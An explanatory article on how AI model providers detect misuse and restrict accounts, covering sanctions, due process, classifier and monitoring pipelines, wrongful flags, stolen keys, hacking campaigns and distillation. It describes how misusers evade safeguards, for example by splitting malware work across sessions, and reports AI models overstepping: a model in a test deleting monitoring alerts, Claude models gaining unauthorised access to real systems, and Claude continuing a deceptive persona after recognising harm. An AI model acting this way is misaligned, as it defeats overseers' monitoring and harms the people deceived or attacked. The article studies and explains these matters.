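# Account enforcement by AI model providers: how far it curbs misuse and what it costs users who are wrongly restricted

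## What a model provider can do to an account

Account enforcement is any measure a model provider takes against a user's account, from a warning or a usage cap to a permanent ban. A model provider is a company that runs an AI model on its own servers and sells or gives access to it, such as OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. Each of these companies publishes a usage policy (its rules on what people may use the models for) and can cut off users it judges to have broken it. Anthropic (2026) reported 11.4 million banned accounts for the first half of 2026.

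Providers aim these powers at people who write malware, run scams or operate networks of fake accounts. They also restrict some people who have done nothing wrong, and others who have only used a product in a way the provider did not want to sell. How much misuse enforcement stops and how fair it is to the people it wrongly restricts are equally important questions. Both depend on how much a provider can know about an account, which is less than one might expect, especially when software writes the inputs.

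### How an agent reaches a model

An agent is an AI model that runs in a loop with tools, so that it takes many actions on one instruction. The model only produces text. The software around it, called a harness, turns that text into actions such as opening files and sending e-mails. The harness also keeps a record of what has happened so far and calls the model again for the next step. Some harnesses come from the provider, like Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code. Many come from third parties, and the provider doesn't control those.

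Suppose the owner of a small online shop wants an agent to answer customers' e-mail. She downloads a free harness, installs it on a rented server, and connects it to the shop's mailbox, order database and payment service. A customer writes that a parcel never came. The harness packs the e-mail, the owner's standing instructions and a list of available tools into a request and sends it to the provider. The provider's server checks her credentials, runs the model and returns an instruction to look up order 1182. The harness does the lookup and sends the result back in a second request, along with everything that went before. The next reply is an instruction to refund the customer, and the harness carries it out. The agent repeats this all day, mostly with nobody watching.

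The credentials can be of two kinds. An API key is a long secret string that lets a program use the model directly, and the provider bills the account for each request. A subscription login is the one a person uses for the chat app at a flat monthly price; a harness can sometimes reuse it. The choice matters because it decides which contract applies. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* cover its API keys. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) cover individual subscriptions, and they forbid automated access unless the user has an API key or Anthropic explicitly permits it. A shop owner who plugs her subscription into a downloaded harness may therefore be in breach before the agent has answered one e-mail. (This was the issue in the 2026 dispute over OpenClaw, an open-source agent.)

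The provider receives the text of every request and reply, including the tool calls and the results the harness sends back. It also knows the account, the payment details, the volume and timing of requests, and the network address they come from, though in this case the address belongs to the company that rents out the server. It cannot see whether the refund went through, whether order 1182 exists, or whether there is a shop at all. A fraudster posing as a shop to collect card numbers could send almost identical requests. The provider can tell even less when the user buys access from a reseller, a third party that sells access through accounts it controls, usually without permission, because the requests of many strangers then arrive under one name.

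Users are responsible for more than the provider can see. Under Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, people who build or deploy agents must make sure that the agents' actions comply too, including actions through tools, browsers and connected systems. Cornelißen (2026) concludes in *Claudes neue Usage Policy*, a German guide for product teams, that "the agent did it by itself" is no excuse.

### The range of sanctions

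Providers have a fairly long list of things they can do short of a ban. In rough order of severity:

| Sanction | What changes | Who feels it |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | The model or a filter declines one request, or the model ends one conversation | Whoever sent the request |
| Warning | Nothing yet, but the provider has put the account on notice | The account holder |
| Usage cap | The account can send fewer requests in a given time | The account holder and anyone waiting on the agent |
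| Loss of a feature | One model or tool stops working for the account | Users whose work depends on that feature |
| Suspended key | Every program that uses the key gets an error message | All agents on that key, and their users |
| Banned user | The person loses the service | The person, and everyone who relies on that person's agents |
| Banned organisation | Every member loses access through the organisation | Colleagues and customers who did nothing |

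This order applies to a person at a keyboard, but it is less clear-cut for an agent. If the shop's agent hits a rate limit (a cap on how much an account may use a model in a given time), it stops as completely as it would if the provider suspended the key, at least until the limit resets.

Anthropic writes in its policy that a blocked request does not by itself indicate a violation, and it offers adjusted safeguards to some verified users, for instance in computer security. A warning is closer to an accusation. Anthropic explains on its support pages that it ties warnings to API customers to thresholds of violating behaviour across the whole account, so a company that serves ten thousand people through one account can get a warning because of a handful of them.

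Sanctions on a whole organisation affect the most people. Anthropic can put an organisation on hold for "unusual activity" while a member's own account remains in good standing. The member then sees a notice and a button to request a review. In April 2026 a company with more than 60 accounts lost access to Claude all at once and later got it back. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic nuked a company's access to Claude* (2026), the only apparent explanation was a false positive, which means the provider flagged or banned an account whose holder had broken no rule.

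Anthropic states that banned individual users of Claude can still log in to delete their account or export their data, though it may restrict the export depending on the violation. But its consumer contract lets the company delete the data once it has terminated access.

### Three aims, one set of tools

Providers use the same sanctions, including bans, for at least three purposes, so a ban is often not a finding that somebody did something dangerous.

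Providers talk most about preventing harm. Most of Anthropic's policy consists of prohibitions for this purpose, such as those on weapons development, malware, fraud and child abuse material.

Providers also enforce regional and commercial terms. Anthropic bans accounts created from unsupported locations, and its policy forbids unauthorised resale, training other AI models on Claude's outputs without permission, and routing other people's requests through consumer subscriptions. Some of these rules also have a safety rationale, since a reseller hides who is making the requests, but a user can break them while doing harmless work. Under the regional rules, a firm may lose access because of its parent company, even if its own conduct is unobjectionable. Cornelißen notes that the October 2026 revision clarified which companies Anthropic excludes because of their location or ownership.

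The third purpose is to protect computing capacity. Models run on expensive hardware, and an agent that works around the clock on a flat-rate plan can cost the provider far more than its owner pays. Anthropic's consumer terms let it raise or lower capacity limits. Its commercial terms also let it suspend service to a customer when providing it would materially increase the company's costs, even if there has been no misconduct.

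If the shop's agent stops working one morning, the cause could be a filter that misclassified refund e-mails as phishing, a subscription used in the wrong harness, or too many requests. These look the same to the owner, but the justification for cutting her off without notice varies greatly. Speed matters when the provider suspects an attack in progress. It matters much less when she is on the wrong price plan, where a message and a deadline would do. Anthropic's ban total also combines breaches of its usage policy, terms of service and regional rules without a breakdown, so outsiders can't treat it as a count of dangerous users.

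### Due process in a private contract

Due process means notice, reasons, a chance to answer, and review by someone who can reverse the decision. The term comes from constitutional law. In the United States, the Fifth and Fourteenth Amendments forbid the government to take a person's life, liberty or property without due process. They do not restrain software companies, even those on which many people's livelihoods depend, so a banned user generally cannot claim a constitutional right to a hearing. The user must rely on the contract, which the provider wrote, and on whatever consumer protection and platform statutes apply where the user lives.

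Due process is still a useful standard for judging providers, as long as it doesn't require court-style procedures. Advance notice would sometimes help an abuser finish the misuse or destroy evidence, and no company could hold hearings before millions of bans. Constitutional law also allows for emergencies, and American courts have long let officials seize spoiled food first and hear the owner afterwards. Urgency can justify acting without warning, but it is a poor reason to withhold an explanation once the danger has passed, or to offer no real review.

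### Suspension and notice in current policies

Anthropic's contract gives subscribers little by that standard. The company may suspend or terminate their access without notice if it believes they have breached the terms, and it owes them no refund. If it ends a subscription bought on its website for another reason, it refunds the unused part. Its total liability is capped at $100 or six months' fees, whichever is more.

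A business with an API key has more protection under its contract. Anthropic must give 30 days' notice to end the contract, unless it reasonably believes that the law prohibits the service. If it is ending the contract over a material breach, the notice must describe the breach, and the customer has those 30 days to fix it. Anthropic can suspend all or part of the service much more easily, on a reasonable belief that the customer or any of its users is breaking the rules. It must make only "reasonable efforts" to give written notice, must restore access as soon as reasonably possible after the problem is fixed, and accepts no liability for the losses. Suspension has the same immediate effect on a running agent as termination, so the 30-day notice period protects the customer's contract more than its work. A customer who disputes the action must first try to settle informally for 45 days and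 then go to binding arbitration.

The usage policy applies in addition to both contracts, and its threshold for action has dropped. ConductAtlas (2026), a site that tracks companies' terms, recorded in April 2026 that Anthropic would act if it learned that a user had violated the policy. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect on 12 November, lets the company warn, throttle, limit, suspend or terminate users if it *suspects* that they may have violated the policy. The practical difference may be small, since the consumer contract already allowed termination on belief alone. Lowering the threshold is still odd, given that a mistaken ban can halt someone's business.

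Under OpenAI's wording before a revision of 20 November 2026, preserved by ConductAtlas, users who break the rules may lose access or face other penalties. OpenAI also reserves the right to withhold access wherever it reasonably believes this necessary to protect its service, its users or anyone else, which on its face requires no violation. The same passage says that users can appeal. OpenAI's help pages direct them to a link in the e-mail announcing the deactivation, with a separate form for those who cannot open the e-mail and a support chat for those who never received one. In its guidance on warnings, *Why did I receive a warning about my account?*, OpenAI also asks users who suspect a compromised account for dates and unrecognised charges, which is sensible because an intruder's requests arrive under the owner's name.

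The wording of Google's general Terms of Service (May 2024) comes closest to due process. Google promises to give advance notice where reasonably possible, explain its reasons and let the user fix the problem, except in cases such as harm to others, legal orders and investigations. But users can have more at stake, because Google may suspend their whole Google Account, including their mail and files.

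At Anthropic, the Safeguards team runs the detection that leads to bans and also reviews appeals. It can reverse a decision, which provides one element of due process, but users don't get a reviewer from outside the team.

### The rule against cruelty to Claude

Anthropic announced its latest usage policy revision on 8 October 2026, five weeks before it took effect. Most of the changes clarify existing rules, partly because Claude now does longer and more independent work, according to Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026). Press coverage focused mostly on a new prohibition on "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior" toward the company's models.

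Anthropic intends this rule for extreme cases. Kimmins (2026), in *AI Giant Bans Users Who Bully Its Chatbot*, quotes the company as saying that it does not cover ordinary frustration, pushback, dark creative themes, or testing and research. But the policy itself, which the contracts incorporate, states the prohibition in a single line with no exceptions.

A user who breaks this rule could be banned, because the policy's general clause on suspension and termination applies to every rule in it. Bans are apparently not the plan, though. *Anthropic is cracking down on people who bully Claude* (Sood, 2026) points out that the new wording does not mention them, and that the main response will remain Claude's ability to end an abusive conversation, which is far milder. Anthropic introduced that feature in August 2025, and a user whose chat Claude ends can open a new one from the same account, according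 to *Anthropic says some Claude models can now end ‘harmful or abusive’ conversations*, a news story reposted by aggregoctt.

The rule doesn't fit well with the usual aims of enforcement, because the possible victim is the model. Anthropic says it is highly uncertain whether Claude has any moral status, and given that uncertainty, a precaution that barely affects users is easy to defend. A ban would harm them more, and it would depend on a judgement about motive. Kimmins notes that it is unclear how Anthropic will tell frustration from gratuitous cruelty. Someone who swears for an hour at an agent that keeps deleting the wrong files may send much the same text as someone who does it for fun.

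## How an account is flagged and judged

Motives are hard to infer from text under almost every rule in a usage policy, and the cruelty rule is an extreme case. Providers handle this in stages. Automated checks that take little compute run on all traffic, more intensive ones run on whatever the first checks flag, and people review some of what remains.

### The stages of detection

Detection starts with a single request and the model's reply. A classifier, a program that sorts inputs into categories, scores this exchange for signs of a violation. According to *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025), Anthropic's classifiers are Claude models prompted or specially trained to look for one type of harm each, and several can run during the same conversation. If one detects a likely attempt to write malware, the system can steer Claude's answer with added instructions or stop it entirely, in real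 time and without human involvement.

Anthropic runs such checks on trillions of tokens (fragments of words), so the amount of computing they need matters. Its newer system, aimed mainly at chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, therefore has two steps. A probe, which needs very little computing, reads the model's internal activity while the model generates text. Exchanges that look suspicious go on to a stronger classifier that reads both sides of the conversation. Since a hit at the first step only leads to a closer look, the system can tolerate fairly frequent false alarms from the probe. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the system refused 0.05% of harmless queries during a month of Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic, though the share of accounts affected can be very different.

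Providers also check uploaded images by computing a hash, a short fingerprint of the file, and comparing it with a database of hashes of known child sexual abuse material. No one has to open the picture. Matching doesn't require guessing what the user meant, but it can't find new images, so providers add classifiers for those. Of the 15,079 reports that Anthropic sent to the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children in the first half of 2026, 12,614 came from hash matching and 2,018 from a classifier for new material. OpenAI sent 126,597 reports in the same months, according to its *Trust & transparency*. When OpenAI's classifiers flag an image, the system removes it temporarily and a human moderator decides whether it is illegal, according to the company's 2024 report under the EU's Digital Services Act.

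Some abuse is visible only across an account's whole activity. A user who asks Claude to click a button on a website may be testing the site or running a click farm that defrauds advertisers. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues) describes how Anthropic tries to tell the two apart. A model first summarizes each exchange, including screenshots, in a few hundred tokens, covering what the user seemed to want and what happened. It then reads hundreds of these summaries together, usually all from one user, and writes a report on the overall pattern, with a harm grade and references to typical exchanges. A reviewer who finds the report convincing checks the cited exchanges and a random sample of others. The random sample matters because the model chose the cited exchanges to support its conclusion.

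Anthropic's staff judged 96% of the exchange summaries accurate enough and 98% complete enough to decide whether there was harm. The summaries came from a 2024 model, so current ones are probably better. Sumers and colleagues call the account-level reports, which matter more for a ban, "highly reliable" but give no figure. Microsoft, which hosts OpenAI's models on its own cloud, uses a simpler method at this stage, based on how often harmful content appears in a customer's traffic and how severe it is.

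Investigators also look for links between accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a report on cases from December 2025 to August 2026, describes a contractor who used Claude to write government briefings on Chinese dissidents. Shared infrastructure led investigators to a second group of accounts under the same operator. Such links are good leads but weaker as proof, because unrelated people can share infrastructure. In another set of cases, Anthropic was following up a commercial VPN exit, an address that many customers may use to reach the internet. The shop owner's agent has a similar problem because anyone could have previously rented the server it runs on.

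### Who makes the decision

According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), trained staff at the company assess flagged accounts in context. They can find a violation, pass the case on for deeper review or dismiss it. If they find a bannable offence, OpenAI may also ban the user's other accounts. In routine cases, according to the 2024 report, human reviewers typically judge individual violations, while software tallies them for each account and sends the warnings. Users who repeatedly violate the rules can lose access to a service or their whole account.

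When suspicious activity on its strongest cybersecurity models passes a threshold, OpenAI may temporarily withdraw access and review the activity afterwards, according to *Cybersecurity checks*, its documentation for developers. The company warns that legitimate defensive work will occasionally trigger these checks because it is still calibrating the system.

At Microsoft, AI models review a sample of a flagged customer's traffic by default, and employees step in "as necessary". Some customers get approval to switch off human review and the data storage it needs, which is usually reasonable for confidential data. Automated review may continue, though, and Microsoft can still limit their access based on it. Customers with the most sensitive data may therefore depend most on automated review.

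Anthropic says its enforcement combines automated systems and human review, and Sumers and colleagues report that people confirmed violations before acting on the computer-use summaries. Human confirmation can't be the usual procedure for all 11.4 million bans in half a year, because at five minutes per case it would have taken more than 900 people working full time. Software probably made most of these decisions. Many may have been against fake accounts soon after sign-up, when there is little conversation to read and the evidence is an e-mail address or a payment card.

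### A study of 832 banned accounts

The most detailed public description of whom this process catches comes from Anthropic. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analyses 832 accounts that the company banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. The accounts were chosen because they had enough detail to map the activity onto MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' techniques, so they are neither all such accounts nor a random sample. The mapping produced 13,873 observations.

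They also gave each account an AI Risk Enablement Score from 0 to 100, which adds up three components: the actor's threat profile, the model's contribution to the requested harm, and the actual or potential impact. Traditional risk formulas multiply such factors, because an attack fails if any one of them is missing. Guru and colleagues added them so that a case still scores above zero when one component is missing or unclear. Multiplying would give zero to both someone who builds working malware but has no known victim and a beginner who accidentally produces a self-spreading exploit while playing with a coding agent.

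Addition makes sense for deciding which cases an analyst should read first. It would be a poor basis for a ban, because the beginner can get a high score without meaning any harm. Guru and colleagues present the score as a measure of how concerning a case is, not as a test of guilt.

The share of accounts at medium risk or above rose from 33% in the first half of the period to 56% in the second. Around 80% of the actors used Claude Code, but they were no riskier than those who used the chat app or the API. Technical skill was also a weak predictor of risk. When skill was excluded from the risk score, its correlation with the remaining components was 0.28, so it accounted for about 8% of their variation. The number of techniques an actor used predicted risk no better.

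Guru and colleagues learned more from what the actors asked for. The 54 who used Claude for lateral movement, which means moving from one compromised machine to others in the same network, had an average risk score of 56.4 out of 100, compared with 46.8 for the whole group. An espionage campaign that Anthropic exposed in November 2025 scored 100 but used 30 techniques, fewer than some low-risk accounts. It stood out because its operators had built a harness that let Claude chain the steps together by itself. Anthropic says it is developing signals to detect that kind of chaining.

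This evidence covers only people Anthropic had already caught, which limits what anyone can conclude from it. Without knowing how many harmless users work with Claude Code, one can't tell from the 80% figure whether its users are more likely to be attackers. The selection of cases may also have inflated the figure, since the study required detail and coding agents leave detailed records. Guru and colleagues concede that better detection may explain part of the rise in risk. They point out that requests also shifted towards work inside compromised networks, but better detection of such work would produce the same shift.

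The weak link between skill and risk could also be partly a result of how accounts enter the sample. Suppose Anthropic tends to ban an account if it shows either great skill or serious harm. Unskilled users who do little harm would then tend to be left out, and the link between skill and harm would look weaker in the sample than it is among attackers in general. The most skilled attackers may also be missing, because nobody noticed them.

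The study has no comparison group of innocent accounts, which is its biggest gap for restricted users. If Anthropic banned a legitimate security tester by mistake, that person would appear in the data as a threat actor, so the study can't show how often detection flags the wrong user.

### Why rare abuse produces many wrong flags

To work that out, one needs the base rate, which is the share of all accounts that really are abusive. Call it *b*. Let *d* be the share of abusive accounts that the detector flags and *f* the share of innocent accounts that it flags by mistake. Out of *N* accounts, the detector then flags *N* × *b* × *d* abusive ones and *N* × (1 − *b*) × *f* innocent ones. The share of flags that are right, known as precision, is the first number divided by the sum of the two, and *N* cancels out:

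precision = (*b* × *d*) ÷ (*b* × *d* + (1 − *b*) × *f*)

Take a provider with 10 million accounts, of which 0.1% are abusive. Its detector flags 95% of the abusive accounts and only 0.1% of the innocent ones, which sounds excellent. A second review then confirms 95% of the right flags and clears 90% of the wrong ones. (These numbers are invented for illustration.)

| | Abusive accounts | Innocent accounts | Precision |
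|---|---|---|---|
| All accounts | 10,000 | 9,990,000 | |
| Flagged by the detector | 9,500 | 9,990 | 49% |
| Still flagged after the second review | 9,025 | 999 | 90% |

If the provider banned everyone the detector flagged, more than half of the banned users would be innocent. The detector wrongly flags only one innocent account in a thousand, but there are 999 innocent accounts for every abusive one. The second review spares nearly 9,000 innocent users and leaves 999 banned, but it also lets another 475 abusers go.

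The result depends heavily on the base rate. Without review, the same detector would reach 91% precision if 1% of accounts were abusive, but only 9% if 0.01% were. A provider could reasonably let software ban accounts during a wave of fraudulent sign-ups, when most suspected accounts are fake. Automatic bans would be much harder to defend for something like weapons development, which is presumably very rare among users, even though the higher stakes make a provider more eager to act.

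A second review helps more if it brings in new information. A reviewer who only rereads the flagged text will tend to repeat the classifier's mistake, and so will a second model trained on similar data. The account's history is better evidence, as is an explanation from the account holder, who may be able to say what a flagged script was for. Asking the user can make enforcement more accurate, though it is usually seen only as a matter of fairness and abusers may lie.

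Outsiders lack the main figures needed to do this calculation. OpenAI's 2024 report has a section on accuracy and possible error rates that covers reviewer training and a moderation model's 42% improvement on an internal test, but it doesn't give the share of accounts wrongly restricted. OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* states that human oversight mitigates erroneous outcomes, but it doesn't give a rate either. Successful appeals reveal some mistakes, but only among people who appeal.

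### What agents add

Agents make more requests than people, so they set off more false alarms even if they behave just as well. If the 0.05% rate at which Anthropic's weapons classifiers refused harmless queries applied equally to everyone, a person who sends 20 messages a day would set off a false alarm about once in 100 days. The shop's agent, at 2,000 requests a day, would average one every day. A rule that suspends accounts after five flags in a week would therefore suspend the shop's account but not the person's.

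Dividing the number of flags by the number of requests would fix this, but it would let an attacker hide a little misuse in a lot of harmless traffic. An agent's flags would also cluster because it repeats the same job. If the wording of its refund emails resembles phishing, it may trigger the filter hundreds of times. And because the harness resends the earlier conversation with every new request, a classifier may process the same suspicious passage repeatedly.

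Ordinary programming can also look like an attack. In an August 2026 thread on OpenAI's forum, *Improving transparency around automated Cyber Abuse enforcement*, a developer described triggering automated enforcement while using OpenAI's coding agent Codex to build a tool that lets a platform's own users and administrators export account records. In Anthropic's September report, an attacker who had broken into a software company used Claude to build tools for bulk exports of its customers' data. The code for the two jobs may well be similar. They differ in whether the person has permission, which the provider can rarely check.

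Le (2026), a startup user, reported on Microsoft's support forum that they received a warning about suspicious activity after a single run and then couldn't deploy any model for several days. A Microsoft moderator confirmed that the platform's abuse detection had temporarily blocked the account's resource. Both stories show that an account can be flagged after little activity, but neither proves a false positive, because outsiders must rely mostly on what the users say they were doing.

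Agents also allow abuse in which every exchange looks harmless. The clearest example in the September report is a network of more than 20 dating apps run by a China-based studio. The studio advertised the service as fully human, but about three in four profiles were personas run by Claude. The rest were real people the studio paid to handle video calls and other checks that would have exposed a bot. In two weeks of April 2026, Anthropic found more than 4,700 personas talking to at least 25,000 people. Users paid for in-app coins to keep chatting.

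Anthropic found that the deception was "not visible from inside any exchange". Claude's standing instructions resembled those of an ordinary role-play or companion app. They forbade the personas to reveal that they were automated, but that is normal in role-play when the human knows it is a game. The exchanges were deceptive because these people thought they were talking to a human being, which was evident from the app's advertising but never had to appear in a request. In a few of the exchanges Anthropic sampled, Claude's reasoning identified the harm, but Claude continued in character.

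The studio also divided the work among providers. Claude ran the personas, another company's model suggested replies for the paid humans, and a third model made the profile pictures, so no provider's logs covered the whole operation. The links between accounts were more useful to Anthropic. Most of the accounts belonged to Chinese proxy networks, which Anthropic says it often disrupts through its general detection of account abuse. A dishonest companion app with a normal business account would be much harder to find, and an honest app could be suspected because it produces the same kind of text.

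Splitting a task over time can also weaken safeguards. Claude refused nine of ten openly malicious requests from an Iranian malware developer in the report, but the safeguards performed less consistently when the developer broke the work into small pieces across separate sessions. This is a strong argument for judging whole accounts, although doing so means that software reads far more of what innocent users write.

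### Whose act was it?

Suppose the provider's logs show the shop's agent probing another company's servers. The shop owner, or an employee with access to the key, may have ordered it. A thief may be using the key. A customer may have sent an email with hidden instructions that the agent followed, which is known as prompt injection. Or the agent may have chosen a bad way to do a legitimate task, without anyone intending the probing. The contract makes the owner responsible in most of these cases, but the sensible response is different in each.

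Account theft is common enough that a provider should consider it early. ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Warns Infostealer Malware Is Stealing Claude Sessions, Risking Unauthorized Account Access* (2026) describes malware that copies a login session from the owner's computer, letting the thief use the account without a password. Attackers also run entire hacking campaigns on stolen API keys. A new network address or a sudden jump in volume may reveal the theft, but an owner who moves an agent to a bigger server produces the same signs. If an account looks compromised, OpenAI may suspend it temporarily to protect the owner, which stops the thief without accusing the owner of misuse.

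Prompt injection leaves better evidence. The planted text normally reaches the model as part of a request, so the provider may have logged it next to the action it caused. OpenAI warns that giving its coding agent internet access can lead to prompt injection and leaked credentials. Anthropic lists injecting prompts into other people's OpenClaw agents among the methods opportunistic criminals use. A reviewer who looked at what the agent did but not at what it had just read would blame the owner.

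Providers rely on their customers to help tell one user from another. OpenAI lets a business attach a "safety identifier" to each end user's requests. If suspicious cyber activity passes the threshold and there are no identifiers, the whole organisation may lose access to the model. With identifiers, OpenAI can restrict only the person concerned, after human review and warnings. Anthropic also advises API customers to assign user IDs so that it can target its action more narrowly. Assigning identifiers takes little effort and protects colleagues and customers who did nothing wrong, but it depends on the honesty of the business, which could invent identifiers to spread its own misuse across many apparent users. An identifier also can't show whether the user asked for the harmful act or the agent came up with it.

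Agents sometimes come up with such acts themselves. In a cybersecurity test, OpenAI asked its model GPT-5.3-Codex to break into a simulated network without setting off too many alarms. The model set them off, then found a key in a log file, used it to get into the monitoring system and deleted the alerts. The test's designers had asked for an attack but had not intended that route. More seriously, Anthropic disclosed on 30 July 2026 that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in three incidents. It began an in-depth analysis, planned an independent review with the evaluation organisation METR, and treated the incidents as a problem of alignment and security.

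If a customer's agent did the same thing, the logs would show a break-in from the customer's account, and a classifier would be right to flag it. Banning the customer would stop that one agent, but the fault would lie at least partly in the model, which the provider would keep selling to everyone else.

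## What bans interrupt, and how banned users come back

When the account holder is at fault, a ban works best if it comes before the harm and the person can't simply open another account. Both conditions often fail. A break-in can take a few hours while detection takes weeks, and large operations keep thousands of accounts so that losing some doesn't stop them.

### Three hacking campaigns

A group that Anthropic calls GTG-1002, and considers sponsored by the Chinese state, ran the espionage campaign that scored 100 in the study of banned accounts. Its operators chose the targets, and Claude Code then looked for weaknesses, tested stolen passwords and sorted the stolen data. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the AI did 80 to 90% of the hands-on work. In one example of a database theft, Claude worked for two to six hours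 and the human operator for five to twenty minutes. The group targeted about 30 organisations and broke into a handful of them.

Anthropic noticed the campaign in mid-September 2025, traced it over the next ten days and banned accounts as it found them. It gives no start date, so outsiders can't tell how long the group had been active. In an investigation like this, banning the first account right away stops its attacks but may warn the operators before the provider has found their other accounts. The provider can learn more by waiting, but victims lose more data in the meantime.

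The bans stopped the group from using its agents but did not undo what the agents had already done. In the database theft, Claude had created a hidden user account that would let the attackers back in. Anthropic also found evidence that the group passed its access to other teams after the first phase, and those teams may not have needed Claude. Anthropic's warning probably helped the breached organisations more than the bans did, because only they could close the hidden accounts.

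The second campaign came from an actor that Anthropic calls GTG-20006 and links to Midnight Blizzard, a hacking group that Western governments attribute to Russia's foreign intelligence service. The actor targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe, and had a particular interest in drones. It copied the mailboxes of at least two makers of drone components and took more than 300,000 national identity records from a government authority in North Africa. Its agents checked whether security products recognised its malware and, if so, rewrote it until they didn't.

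Anthropic says it disrupted this activity, but doesn't say when the misuse began or when it banned the actor. The actor spent several days on one task alone, taking apart the software of a drone's vision system, so the ban can't have been immediate. Anthropic doesn't report whether the actor came back.

A ban could still have seriously disrupted this actor's work. Attackers must repeatedly rewrite malware that security products detect. If they lose the agents that do this, they must return to slower human work or find another model. Bans are therefore more useful against ongoing work than against a theft that is already complete.

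The third case is the only one with a known duration. Affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal collective that steals data and demands money not to publish it, found keys to AI services in the systems they broke into. They used one victim's key for about three weeks. In that time they compromised a French retail chain, probed an identity platform and continued their attack on a nonprofit. One of them also kept building an online shop for stolen payment cards.

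The group needed far less than three weeks to do serious damage. In another break-in, it went from a single stolen developer token to full control of the victim's cloud systems in about three hours. In a third, it copied more than 2,100 sets of login tokens from over 40 companies in about 34 hours. If Anthropic had cut off the stolen key after one day, the group would have lost 20 of its 21 days of access, and the retail chain might have been spared. But that would not have helped anyone attacked in the first three hours. Anthropic banned the accounts it linked to the group and contacted victims and authorities. It doesn't say whether the group later returned.

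### Why a stolen key's owner is hit first

Anyone who has an API key can use it. Anthropic says a thief can sell a stolen key, use it for computing at someone else's expense, and hide behind the owner's name. In the spring of 2026, a French-speaking hacktivist working alone ran a month-long campaign against European political parties, media and think tanks using only stolen keys, and broke into at least 14 of 42 targets. In every case of this kind where Anthropic traced the stolen keys, they came from its customers' systems, not its own.

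Suppose the shop owner accidentally publishes her key along with her website's code, which is a common way for keys to get stolen. A thief starts using it to scan other companies' servers. The provider notices and suspends the key. Her refund agent stops at its next request, and customers wait until she creates and installs a new key. The thief may have 50 keys, in which case he has lost 2% of his supply and switches to another.

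If the provider bans her whole organisation, she can't create a new key. She then has to appeal against an accusation based on logs of a real attack that she had nothing to do with.

Suspending a stolen key is still usually in its owner's interest. The thief is running up her bill and attacking strangers in her name, and a warning alone would let him continue until she read it. She needs the provider to suspend only the key, explain at once what happened, and let her issue a replacement. That could limit the outage to an hour or so, while an appeal might take days.

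A real attacker can also falsely claim that someone stole the key. A reviewer can check whether the account's usual work, such as answering refund emails, continued during the attack, which would suggest two users. This isn't proof, because an attacker could keep up a harmless routine on purpose, but an account with months of ordinary work deserves more benefit of the doubt than one that is two days old.

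Replacing a stolen key may not stop the theft. Anthropic describes malware that stayed on victims' computers and kept collecting new logins after the old ones were reset. An owner who replaces her key without removing the malware will lose the new one too, and a provider that counts repeated incidents against her would be punishing her twice for the same infection.

Companies that build on AI models are especially exposed. Another criminal, GTG-50020, stole an AI vendor's keys and automatically switched his attacks to run on them. Attacks from the same infrastructure then hit about 30 AI companies in roughly four days. A provider that reacts only to the traffic could ban a company whose keys have been stolen.

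### Bans that came early

Influence operations give providers a better chance to act in time, because operators must write their material before publishing it. Anthropic removed an account behind about 70 fake news sites, which it traced to a French advertising agency. The network had published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages, and most of those Anthropic found had drawn little visible response. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two banned groups of accounts whose posts also drew little response. One group posed as ordinary Americans who blamed data centres for their electricity bills.

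These operations might have failed without a ban, so they are weak evidence that enforcement works. Anthropic observes that influence operations often fail to reach a real audience. Those with a large audience tend to have their own outlets. For example, Anthropic banned an account that produced pro-Russian material for a radio station in the Central African Republic. The Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary organisation, had created that station in 2017, years before Claude existed. The ban stopped the account from using Claude to write material, but it didn't stop the station from broadcasting.

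Some operators also prepare for losing accounts. One group that OpenAI banned had used ChatGPT to edit reports about its own work, including one on its Facebook operations that recommended creating backup accounts. The recommendation concerned Facebook, but a group that expects bans there probably expects them from AI providers too.

A case from May 2026 shows how quickly a banned operator can return. Anthropic found a platform that gave dozens of life scientists covert access to Claude from regions where the company doesn't offer it. One user asked for help with a grant application for research that would make a virus more transmissible. Anthropic banned all the accounts it connected with the platform and worked with partners to take down the networks behind it. The operator regained access within days and was developing the platform further within weeks, and the platform's users continued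 to reach Claude.

The classifier for biological risks had blocked the exchanges about that grant application before anyone was banned. Such blocks apply to whoever sends the request, so they don't depend on recognising a returning user. But they didn't prevent all help with the research, since Claude later gave editorial help with write-ups of it. The ban also affected civilian researchers, because the platform served them as well as researchers from military institutions. In a separate 30-day check of work linked to adversarial states, Anthropic found that most of it was ordinary civilian science.

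### Distillation and replaceable accounts

The largest known returns of banned users involve distillation rather than hacking. Distillation is training one AI model on the answers of another, usually stronger one. Companies routinely do this with their own models, but Anthropic forbids others to do it with Claude without permission. It also doesn't sell access in China.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused three Chinese AI companies of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The average was fewer than 700 exchanges per account, about as many as one shop's AI agent could send in a morning. The companies bought access from resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the distillation traffic with requests from unrelated customers. Whenever Anthropic banned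 an account, a new one replaced it.

Seven months later Anthropic published a second set of figures. All are minimums or approximate, and the periods differ.

| Company | Exchanges disclosed in February | Exchanges disclosed in September | Period of the September figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | none | 151 million | May to July |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 23 million | May to July |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
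| Zhipu | none | 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | none | 400,000 | 20 days in March and April |
| MiniMax | 13 million | no figure | |

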